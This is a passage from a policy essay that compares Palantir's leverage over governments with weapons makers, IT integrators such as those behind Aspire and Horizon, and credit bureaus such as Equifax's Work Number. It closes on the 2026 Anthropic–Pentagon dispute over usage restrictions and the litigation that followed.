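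A low margin doesn't prove that a contractor lacks power either. Lockheed has more power over the Pentagon than Palantir does, yet it earns far less on each dollar of revenue. Many weapons contracts reimburse the supplier's costs and add a fee. If Lockheed expected a job to cost $100 million and agreed to a fee of $10 million, its margin would be about 9%. If the next contract assumed costs of $150 million and a fee of $15 million, the margin would be the same, but the government would pay $55 million more. US law forbids fees that rise automatically with spending during a contract, but negotiators can still base the next contract on the previous one's costs.

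The Pentagon can at least examine those costs, because a company that sells a major weapon without competition generally has to give it certified cost figures. The purchasing reforms of the 1990s, which Palantir relied on when it sued the Army, exempted commercial products from this requirement. The Department of Defense also warned that commercial suppliers seldom give the government detailed technical data, so relying on them makes vendor lock more likely. An official negotiating with Palantir may therefore know less about the company's costs than one negotiating with Lockheed, and may have no better right to the design.

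### Government IT before Palantir

Large IT integrators resemble Palantir more closely than weapons makers do because they handle records about the public. Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues studied them in *Digital Era Governance* (2006), which compared Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the Netherlands. They judged each government's IT by how many projects it had to scrap, how its prices compared with private-sector prices and how modern its systems were. They compared these results with the power of the IT industry, which was greater where a few companies had most of the market and the government had kept little IT expertise.

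Governments facing more powerful contractors generally had worse IT. Britain, which did worst, had given very large contracts to a handful of companies, the biggest being the American firm EDS, and had moved many of its own specialists to those companies. The Dutch government did much better, having kept more of its expertise and spread its work more widely.

Seven countries are too few to prove that contractor power was the cause. Even if power and performance were unrelated, there would be a one-in-seven chance that the country with the most powerful contractors also had the worst systems. The cause could also run the other way, since a government that manages technology badly may lose its best engineers and then hand everything to a contractor out of desperation. But either explanation gives a government a reason to keep people who can judge what it buys. Britain is now giving itself the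 same advice, 20 years later, about Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir.

### Aspire

The British tax authority's experience shows that a very large customer can get out of a contract but may lose money first. The Inland Revenue outsourced its IT to EDS in 1994. In 2003 a new tax credit system that EDS had built went badly wrong, and many low-income families got their money late. EDS later agreed to pay £71.25 million in compensation, but £26.5 million of that depended on the company winning more government work, so the government could collect the full amount only if it kept hiring EDS.

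By then the Inland Revenue had held a competition for a new contract, called Aspire, and chosen the French company Capgemini, with Fujitsu as its main partner. According to a 2006 National Audit Office (NAO) report, the department offered to pay some of the bidders' costs to persuade companies to compete against EDS, its supplier for ten years. Capgemini took over the work in July 2004, and about 3,000 EDS staff moved to it.

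When a service changes hands, British employment law generally moves its workers to the new supplier on their existing terms, so the people who understood the tax systems could keep running them under a different employer. Palantir sells access to its own product, and the product's engineers and source code usually stay with the company when a customer leaves. In this respect, an integrator can be easier to replace than a platform, even when the integrator does far more work.

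After changing supplier, the tax authority became dependent on the new one. The department, which became HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) in 2005, had expected to spend about £4 billion over ten years. The NAO's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found that HMRC had spent £7.9 billion by March 2014 and put the likely total by 2017 at £10.4 billion. Some of the money paid for work that nobody had planned in 2004, including the systems of the customs service, which had merged with the Inland Revenue. The suppliers made £1.2 billion in profit, which was about 15% of HMRC's spending and more than twice the profit the department had originally modelled.

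HMRC had also given up some of its bargaining power. Under pressure to find quick savings, it had agreed to extend the contract by three years and weaken its own rights to compare prices and bring in competitors. The savings helped the managers at the time but left their successors dealing with a stronger supplier. Hold-up can therefore arise without any threat from the supplier, when a customer short of cash willingly trades away its contractual rights.

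Leaving was risky because Aspire's systems collected about £500 billion in tax a year. In early 2015 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee doubted that HMRC had the skills or a good enough plan to manage without it. HMRC then decided to leave in stages. It took some services back early, set up its own company to employ technical staff, and kept Capgemini on certain systems for longer. Aspire ended in June 2017, but Capgemini and Fujitsu continued to work for HMRC under smaller contracts.

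HMRC's Aspire contract cost about £800 million a year, some 17 times the yearly average for Palantir's NHS contract, which is capped at £330 million in total. HMRC's exit suggests that size alone doesn't make a government computer contract permanent. But the NHS timetable looks optimistic by comparison, because HMRC was one organisation with a legal right to run its own systems, and it still needed years of preparation and some help from the supplier it was leaving.

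### Booz Allen's Treasury contracts

Customers tend to leave contracts most quickly when the contracts matter little to them. In January 2026 the US Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology contractor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company had failed to protect taxpayers' data. Charles Littlejohn, who had worked at the tax service through Booz Allen, had stolen the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and given them to journalists. A judge had sentenced him to five years in prison two years before the cancellation.

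The Treasury's cancellation of Booz Allen's contracts shows that Washington can dismiss a well-connected contractor almost overnight. But the contracts were worth only $4.8 million a year, about 0.04% of Booz Allen's roughly $12 billion in annual revenue, and the Treasury could do without the work. The IRS has awarded Palantir far larger sums, and nobody has tested whether it could end Palantir's work as easily.

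Bessent's decision also made a public example of Booz Allen for a leak that had embarrassed the president, years after the leak and after the court case had ended. Other contractors who saw this would think carefully before refusing an order from the White House, which fits Michaels's argument that outsourcing can strengthen the executive.

### Horizon

The worst harm a government computer system has done to people in Britain came from a supplier with no evident political programme. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, accounting software built by ICL, a British company owned by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used Horizon to record sales and cash. If the software showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office held them responsible for the difference.

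Faults in Horizon could create a shortfall where no money was missing. The Post Office told sub-postmasters that the system was reliable, made many of them pay, and prosecuted others for theft or false accounting. It could bring criminal cases without going through the police or the public prosecutor. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had no means of getting that evidence. Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults in the system and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office for years denied was possible.

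More than 900 people were convicted over about 16 years in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted roughly 700 of them. Sub-postmasters won in the High Court in December 2019, when the judge found that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament did the same for Scotland. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 claimants.

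Fujitsu remained a government supplier throughout. The data company Tussell counted £6.8 billion of public contracts for Fujitsu between 2012 and early 2024. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, who ran its European business, told MPs that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute to the redress. Fujitsu also promised to stop bidding for new government business until the inquiry ended, except where it already worked for the customer or the government needed its skills. In 2025 Northern Ireland's government awarded it a £125 million contract for a new land registry system.

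The Post Office couldn't stop using Horizon. It hired IBM to replace the software in the mid-2010s but gave up. It later tried to write a replacement itself, abandoned that plan after the costs multiplied, and kept extending Fujitsu's contract. Each owner therefore inherits the expense of Horizon from the last, much as critics fear will happen with Palantir's software.

Yet Fujitsu did not have state-like power in the ordinary sense. The Post Office, not Fujitsu, decided to make sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls and to prosecute them, and judges and juries accepted its evidence. Fujitsu never took an option away from ministers by refusing to do something. Courts had the legal power to overrule the Post Office at any time, but they failed to do so for two decades because the people who knew about the faults didn't tell the people who needed to know.

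Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, was an ordinary contractor, so calling Palantir one is not very reassuring. People who worry about Karp's opinions may be worrying about the wrong thing, since Fujitsu had no published views on national service or Western culture and its software still ruined these lives. The harm required a fault in the software, a customer that wanted to believe the computer, and a rule that made the computer hard to challenge.

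Palantir often points to its logs as a safeguard, but a log protects an accused person only if she knows it exists and can make somebody produce it. Horizon also kept detailed records, but the Post Office's contract limited how many it could request each year without paying more, and prosecutors often didn't ask for them.

### Who writes the specification

Integrators differ from Palantir most in that they have mostly built systems to a specification the state owned. Parliament sets the rate of income tax, HMRC writes the rules for applying it, and Capgemini's programmers had to make the computer follow them. If the result was wrong, a taxpayer could do the sum on paper and take HMRC to a tribunal. Horizon also had a simple standard of this kind, since the figure on the screen should have matched the cash in the branch. The scandal was that nobody with authority checked properly when it didn't.

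Palantir sells a finished product that its customers then adapt. The government may own the resulting data model, but it didn't specify the underlying platform, and updates come from a company that serves hundreds of other customers. The law also doesn't define a correct value for some of the software's outputs, such as a score for an address. If officers knock on the wrong door, the family there can show that the person they want doesn't live there, but it can't show that the score was wrong, because even a high score leaves some chance that the address is wrong.

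An agency can close much of this gap by writing its own specification for the parts that affect people, including how often a score may be wrong, and testing each update against it before use. Governments already do this with aircraft, which must pass the military's own tests before pilots fly them. Doing the same for software would cost more than accepting the supplier's defaults, and it would require in-house engineers, whom Dunleavy and his colleagues found in short supply.

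## How Palantir compares with credit bureaus

Companies scored people long before Palantir existed. A credit bureau collects records of how people repay their debts and sells reports based on those records, mainly to lenders. The three large American bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each hold files on more than 200 million people. Landlords and some employers also buy reports, and public agencies pay bureaus to check applicants' identities and incomes. The people in the files aren't the bureaus' customers, so they can't switch to a competitor.

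Credit bureaus come closer to setting rules for the public than weapons makers or IT integrators do. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for buyers with small deposits, has long required a 3.5% deposit from borrowers with a credit score of at least 580 and 10% from those just below that. On a $300,000 house, a one-point difference in score can raise the deposit from $10,500 to $30,000. Officials chose the threshold, but a borrower's score depends on a private formula and a bureau's records.

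The bureaus also help decide what those records contain. In 2023 they stopped reporting medical debts under $500 that had gone to collection agencies. The change helped millions of people, and no legislature voted on it. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to remove all medical debt from credit reports. Industry groups sued, the regulator sided with them after its leadership changed, and a judge struck the rule down that July.

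A bureau can also harm someone through a technical choice. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion report linked him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Engineers who set up Palantir's software for an agency must also choose a matching rule, but the agency holds the records and can check the result against them, whereas the car dealer had only TransUnion's report.

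An agency that drops Palantir keeps its own records but has to rebuild the system that joined them. A credit bureau holds the records itself, so an agency that drops one loses access to them but has little to rebuild.

### The Work Number

Equifax owns The Work Number, a database of pay and employment records that public agencies use to check whether people qualify for benefits. Talx created the database in 1985, and Equifax bought the company in 2007. Employers supply the records voluntarily at the end of each pay period (Hartly, 2025, *Got Your (Work) Number*). Equifax (2025) put the number of these employers at more than 4.4 million.

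Employers that share payroll data with Equifax save time because Equifax confirms employment to banks and landlords for them. Fideres, an economic consultancy, says Equifax also shares revenue with companies that contribute data, and estimates that exclusive deals keep more than 40% of the relevant payroll data from competitors. Luke Farrell, a former White House technology adviser, puts the number of workers covered at 99 million and writes in *The Means-Testing Industrial Complex* that many of them don't know their employer has passed on their data.

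Hartly's survey of official plans found that 39 states, counting Washington, D.C. as one, use Equifax's Work Number database when renewing Medicaid coverage. It found that 42 use their own wage records, which usually arrive only once a quarter and rarely include hours worked. The Work Number's records are typically a few weeks old at most, and Equifax says about 80% of its reports include hours.

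### What agencies pay for it

According to Farrell, the federal agency that runs Medicaid pays Equifax $5 for a record, while Kansas's Department for Children and Families pays $19.39 for the same record. Farrell wants the federal government to negotiate a single price for everyone. He also points out that the Medicaid, food-assistance and heating-assistance offices in one state may each pay for the same person's record.

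Prices have risen quickly. In a letter to Equifax's chief executive, Senators Warren and Wyden (2026) cited New York Times reporting that the price per search rose over four years by 126% in Colorado, 120% in Kansas, 95% in North Carolina and 69% in Connecticut. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth over a similar period. South Dakota's costs more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, though part of that increase could reflect more searches.

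The St. Louis Housing Authority sued Equifax in 2024 over price increases that it said exceeded what they had negotiated. Equifax cited a contract clause that gave it the "categorical right" to change prices with 30 days' notice.

The cost of checking some other way is a better guide to what Equifax can charge than Williamson's theory of hold-up. That theory doesn't explain these increases very well, because an agency invests little in The Work Number that it would lose by leaving. If a caseworker costs an agency $40 an hour and needs half an hour to obtain and read someone's payslips, a manual check costs $20. Equifax can then charge almost $20, even if the agency is free to leave the next day.

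The Equifax division that includes The Work Number had an operating margin of 44.1% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Palantir's 46.9% (Equifax, 2026). Payroll records, like software, cost almost nothing to copy, which helps explain the high margin. But Equifax also has a visible barrier to competition, since a rival can't get payroll records that an employer has promised to Equifax alone.

### Work requirements and the demand for checks

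A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 gave states more reason to buy Equifax's data. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, unless exempt. The rules apply in 43 states, counting Washington, D.C., according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). States must check compliance at least twice a year and use reliable data they already have before asking people for documents.

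Begor has called the law's effect on the business "just massive", but Equifax hasn't received most of the money yet. Its government revenue grew by only a mid-single-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, and MarketBeat reported that Begor expected the gains "principally in 2027". Warren and Wyden asked how much Equifax had spent lobbying on work requirements. Nobody has shown that the company caused Congress to adopt the requirements, though it clearly benefits from them.

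Congress set the requirement at 80 hours, but a gap in Equifax's records can determine who has to prove that they met it. Hartly gives the example of a state that checks someone's hours on 29 April. If the employer last reported its payroll in mid-April, the person will seem to have done no work since. Gig workers may not appear in the records at all. Anyone the state wrongly flags has 30 days to show that they comply or are exempt.

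False records can do harm, just as missing ones can. In a 2024 lawsuit, a Virginia homemaker who was a victim of identity theft said she had lost her food assistance because her Work Number report listed jobs in Alabama and Florida.

No state is known to have completely replaced The Work Number with its own service. Farrell thinks states could build one from income data they already collect, but the quarterly records would need to become more frequent and include hours. Maine doesn't use its quarterly records for Medicaid because they are old and staff have to process them by hand. Food-assistance offices have fewer public sources. *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, lists quarterly wage records and federal tax data for Medicaid only.

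Argyle (2026), a private competitor that lets applicants connect their own payroll accounts, says it is active in more than 10 states. States that switched to it would still depend on a company, but applicants could review the record before the agency saw it.

The new rules also create work for the integrators that run states' eligibility systems. Accenture estimated that changes to Iowa's Medicaid system would cost at least $20 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Errors in such systems can affect as many people as errors in Equifax's data. In 2023 federal officials found that nearly 500,000 children had wrongly lost health coverage because of software errors, Farrell recalls. Many states' systems had checked eligibility for automatic renewal by household, although federal rules required them to check each person separately.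 Because the rule was written down, officials could prove that the software was wrong and order states to restore the coverage.

### Whether the 2017 breach ended the dependence

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on 148 million people from Equifax, equal to 56% of American adults, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They got in through the website where people disputed errors in their files, as GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) explains.

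The IRS was one of Equifax's largest federal customers for checking people's identities online. It had already chosen Experian to take over this work, but Equifax's protest to GAO had put the new contract on hold. Weeks after Equifax's data breach became public, the IRS gave the company a short-term $7.25 million contract. An IRS official told Congress that the agency "either had to stop service" or keep Equifax until GAO ruled. Nextgov's *GAO to IRS* (2017) reported that GAO's spokesman disagreed, saying the IRS could have started with Experian at once by declaring the work critical to the country's interests.

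The IRS suspended the contract in October, after hackers altered an Equifax website to send visitors malware. The suspension meant that new users had to order their tax records by mail, according to Nextgov's *IRS Suspends $7 Million Equifax Contract* (2017). People with existing online accounts could keep using them. GAO rejected Equifax's protest a few days later, and the IRS moved to Experian.

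Other federal work continued on stricter terms. The Social Security Administration changed its contracts to require Equifax to report any future breach promptly, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Reviews Agency Actions in the Wake of Equifax Data Breach*. The agency later became a bigger Equifax customer, with a large new contract that took effect in April 2025.

Equifax lost the identity checks because another bureau could do the same job and had already won the contract. No competitor had an equivalent to The Work Number, so agencies kept buying it despite the breach. After a similar scandal, Palantir would probably lose contracts where a replacement was ready, but the NHS might still need its software until 2029.

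### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act changed

Equifax began as the Retail Credit Company, whose investigators asked neighbours about people's drinking and sex lives. The company sold the answers to insurers and employers, and people generally couldn't see their files. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate consumer information to supply reports to others, for purposes such as lending, insurance and hiring. It also applies to The Work Number, Equifax's database of employment and income records.

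The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit bureaus, probably doesn't cover Palantir's usual government work, because Palantir supplies software that an agency uses to analyse information for its own use. The Privacy Act is more relevant because it applies to a federal agency's records even when a contractor runs the system.

| What a person can do | Credit bureau's report | Federal agency's profile under the Privacy Act |
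|---|---|---|
| See it | Yes, free at least once a year | Yes, if the agency looks up the records by name or number |
| Correct it | The bureau must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days | The agency must correct the record or explain its refusal |
| Learn that it counted against them | Yes, from whoever used the report | Only in some cases, such as computer matching for federal benefits |
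| Limit its use | The bureau may supply it only for purposes the law allows | Disclosure needs consent or an exception, such as a "routine use" |
| Sue | Yes, with $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation even without financial loss | Yes, but damages require a wilful or intentional violation and proof of financial loss |

People's rights against credit bureaus are weaker in practice than on paper. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for failing to investigate disputes properly. A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and a person on Medicaid has the same amount of time to answer a warning about work requirements, so a correction could arrive too late. Sending payslips straight to the state would be safer. Ramirez and 8,184 other people won damages over TransUnion's terrorist alerts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business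 could claim damages in federal court.

The Privacy Act does much less for people immigration officers are looking for. Its rights of access and correction cover only US citizens and permanent residents, apart from a limited extension to citizens of some allied countries. Agencies can also exempt many law-enforcement records, and the Department of Homeland Security has exempted ICE's investigation files. An American whose home ICE visits by mistake could ask to see the address score behind the visit, but the agency could refuse. An immigrant facing deportation can challenge the government's evidence at a hearing, but may never learn what score led officers to visit.

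People have stronger protection when an agency uses a profile to cut a benefit. Since 1988, federal agencies that compare computer records for this purpose have generally had to verify what they find and let the person contest it first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that officials must offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. These protections apply whether the software came from Palantir, Equifax or the agency's own staff.

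### Regulation by function

Congress regulated credit bureaus without having to decide whether they resembled states. It attached duties to what the bureaus did to people, so the law applied to small bureaus as well as large ones and didn't depend on anyone's view of their executives.

In 2023 the European Union's highest court applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Someone refused a loan this way can therefore hold the bureau to the EU's rules on automated decisions, even though the lender made the final decision.

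A law leaves gaps if it defines the function it regulates too narrowly. In the United States, regulators have traditionally treated the name and address at the top of a credit file as outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so bureaus can sell them to data brokers. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that ICE had searched a commercial database containing addresses that Equifax had passed on from utility companies' records. The utilities' data exchange stopped the sales that year. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed bringing more data brokers under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal five months later.

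Legislators could apply similar rules to the scores agencies use to choose whom to visit or investigate, whoever wrote the software. They couldn't copy every right in the 1970 Act, because a warning before a lawful arrest might let a suspect escape. But they could require testing and outside inspection of the scores, and make agencies tell people afterwards when an error had brought officers to their home.

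### The four kinds of supplier compared

The table sets each kind of supplier against the four tests of state-like power.

| Supplier | Exit | Refusal | Rule-setting | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Partly met: a British ministry replaced it, but the NHS expects to need it until 2029 | Not shown: no public case of it switching off a government, though an army at war would be exposed | Not shown: officials set the main policies, but it isn't public who chose the weights in ICE's address scores | Not met on public evidence: London's mayor blocked a contract, though secret settings are hard to check |
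| Weapons makers | Met: replacing the F-35 would take many years | Partly met: US law can compel deliveries at home, but allies rely on American parts and updates | Not met: they don't decide how officials treat the public | Not met: the Senate ended F-22 purchases despite the jobs at stake |
| IT integrators | Partly met: the British tax authority left Aspire after years of work, but the Post Office couldn't replace Horizon | Not shown: Fujitsu took no option away from ministers by refusing to act | Partly met: the state usually writes the rules, but faulty code can change how they apply | Partly met: courts could have stopped the Horizon prosecutions but lacked the evidence for years |
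| Credit bureaus | Partly met: the IRS replaced Equifax for identity checks, but The Work Number has no equal | Not met: agencies could go back to payslips, though slowly | Partly met: bureaus choose how to match records and some of what they report, while customers set the thresholds | Not met: Congress has restricted bureaus since 1970, though people struggle to correct errors |

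## What Palantir's path suggests about frontier AI companies

Equifax sells records, and Palantir sells software that combines them. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, sell software that can read the records and recommend what to do about the person in them. Governments have bought much from these companies only since about 2024, so there is less experience to learn from. But in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had the kind of dispute with the Pentagon that Palantir's critics worry about. Anthropic insisted on limits to what the military could do with its product, and the government cut the company off.

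### How far the AI companies have followed Palantir

Palantir's largest government customers have tended to become dependent on it in similar stages. They start with a free or cheap trial, such as the NHS's £1 pandemic contract. An emergency makes the customer rely on the software, and a wider contract follows. After some years the customer says nobody else can do the work and gives Palantir a direct award, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did. The last stage is a standing programme with its own budget, which Maven became in 2026. Customers can stop at any point, and five police forces in the East Midlands stopped after the trial.

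AI companies have copied Palantir's cheap trials. In August and September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 per agency, Google for 47 cents, and Elon Musk's company xAI for 42 cents. The companies presumably hoped these low prices would lead to larger sales later.

| Company | US government | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement, ceiling $200m (June 2025); $1 offer to agencies (August 2025); agreement for classified work (February 2026) | Memorandum of understanding, no price (July 2025) |
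| Anthropic | Access through Palantir (November 2024); Pentagon agreement, ceiling $200m (July 2025, since cancelled); $1 offer to agencies (August 2025) | Memorandum of understanding, no price (February 2025); pilot assistant for the GOV.UK website (January 2026) |
| Google | Pentagon agreement, ceiling $200m (July 2025); 47-cent offer to agencies (August 2025) | Ministry of Defence cloud contract, £400m (September 2025) |
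| xAI | Pentagon agreement, ceiling $200m (July 2025); 42-cent offer to agencies (September 2025) | No large public contract known |

The ceilings on the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies total $800 million, less than a tenth of the ceiling on Palantir's agreement with the Army. By buying similar products from all four, the Pentagon avoided relying on any one of them, something it hasn't managed to do with the software that joins its data. Britain has gone less far, since its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are statements of intent and Google's defence contract is mainly for cloud computing.

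None of the four companies has a publicly known program of record of its own. Claude reached the emergency stage anyway, because Palantir had built it into software the military already used. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the Pentagon confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the American and Israeli strike on Iran. That was less than a year and a half after Claude first became available through Palantir.

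### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform. From March 2025 the military used a version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision.

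The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

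Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile powers from sabotaging military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because a product can't easily be both too dangerous for the military to use and so essential that the government must compel its supply.

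Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

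The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

That month the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, circulated a similar draft clause. It would have required AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and barred the systems from refusing a task because of the supplier's own policies. The proposal would have extended the Pentagon's position to departments that had no dispute with Anthropic.

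The Pentagon used two different statutes to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation challenged in her court on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and should have let it respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

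The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

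The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work the contract allowed. The judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

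Under these rulings, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon can bar it from its own work and from work that contractors do for the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

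On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Lin's account, in which only the two bans remained in dispute, and with the military's use of Claude in the Iran war.

### Whether Anthropic's rules limited the state

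Anthropic's usage policy for the military was only a contract term. Lin found it undisputed that once a copy of Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic couldn't see what staff asked it, change it or shut it down. If officers had used Claude for a banned purpose, the company might never have known. Its real power was to refuse the next contract or withhold the next model.

That refusal would meet the test used for Palantir only if it stopped the government from doing something it could otherwise have done. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's agreement that week supports him. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards, though Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But Claude had reportedly been the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military kept using it in the war after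 the talks failed. Anthropic's refusal therefore threatened to leave a gap for months while a replacement was tested and installed, but it did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing either use with another company's model.

One part of the dispute comes closer to state-like power. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. He presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. If Michael's description is accurate, though, the arrangement would have been worse than a fixed ban in one respect, because commanders can plan around a published rule but can't know in advance what an executive will decide by phone during a battle.

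Amodei's rules also covered domestic surveillance by AI, a subject Congress could have settled. Under a "lawful use" standard, the government's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, and courts may never see a secret programme. People who fear executive power therefore had some reason to welcome Anthropic's refusal. But they would have no remedy if a later Anthropic chief executive dropped the bans or used the same leverage for a cause they disliked. A statute would bind the government whichever company supplied the model.

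### What refusing the government costs

Anthropic had very little government revenue to lose. Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* allow a closer comparison. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $28.52 billion came in the second and third quarters. That leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter, when it refused Hegseth's terms, or about $18.9 billion at a yearly rate. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the agreement's share of that revenue would have been:

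$0.1 billion ÷ $18.9 billion ≈ 0.5%

If Palantir refused an important demand and lost the US government as a customer, it would lose 41% of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of about $67.8 billion by the third quarter, and the Pentagon's agreement, at $100 million a year, would have been about 0.15% of that. If Anthropic lost the agreement, it could make up the money from other customers in a few days.

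Emerson's reasoning also helps explain why the quarrel escalated. The Pentagon thought it could get similar models elsewhere, and Anthropic hardly needed the Pentagon's money, so neither had to give way.

However, a government can also damage a company's other business. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have hurt the company far more than losing its own contract. Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing, including arrangements with Amazon and Google, which also sell to the Pentagon. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost the computers that run Claude. That danger was greatest in the first month, before Lin's temporary order blocked the ban.

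Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its third-quarter revenue was still more than three and a half times its first-quarter revenue, though sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. The effect on contractors could last longer. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warns that companies using Anthropic's models in federal work risk breaking their contracts and having to rebuild their services.

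Other AI companies will have noticed the consequences of refusing. A developer with slower growth or more government business might have accepted Hegseth's terms, and a young company might not have survived long enough to win in court. If the appeals court's reading stands, the Pentagon can designate a supplier that builds restrictions into its models without showing that the supplier has bad motives. That would let the executive branch pressure every developer with its own rules.

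Palantir's Alex Karp had expected the government to win such a fight. At a technology conference in March 2026, he said that if Silicon Valley took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the result would be the "nationalization of our technology". Gioino paraphrased him as saying that the government would never let AI companies dictate terms to it.

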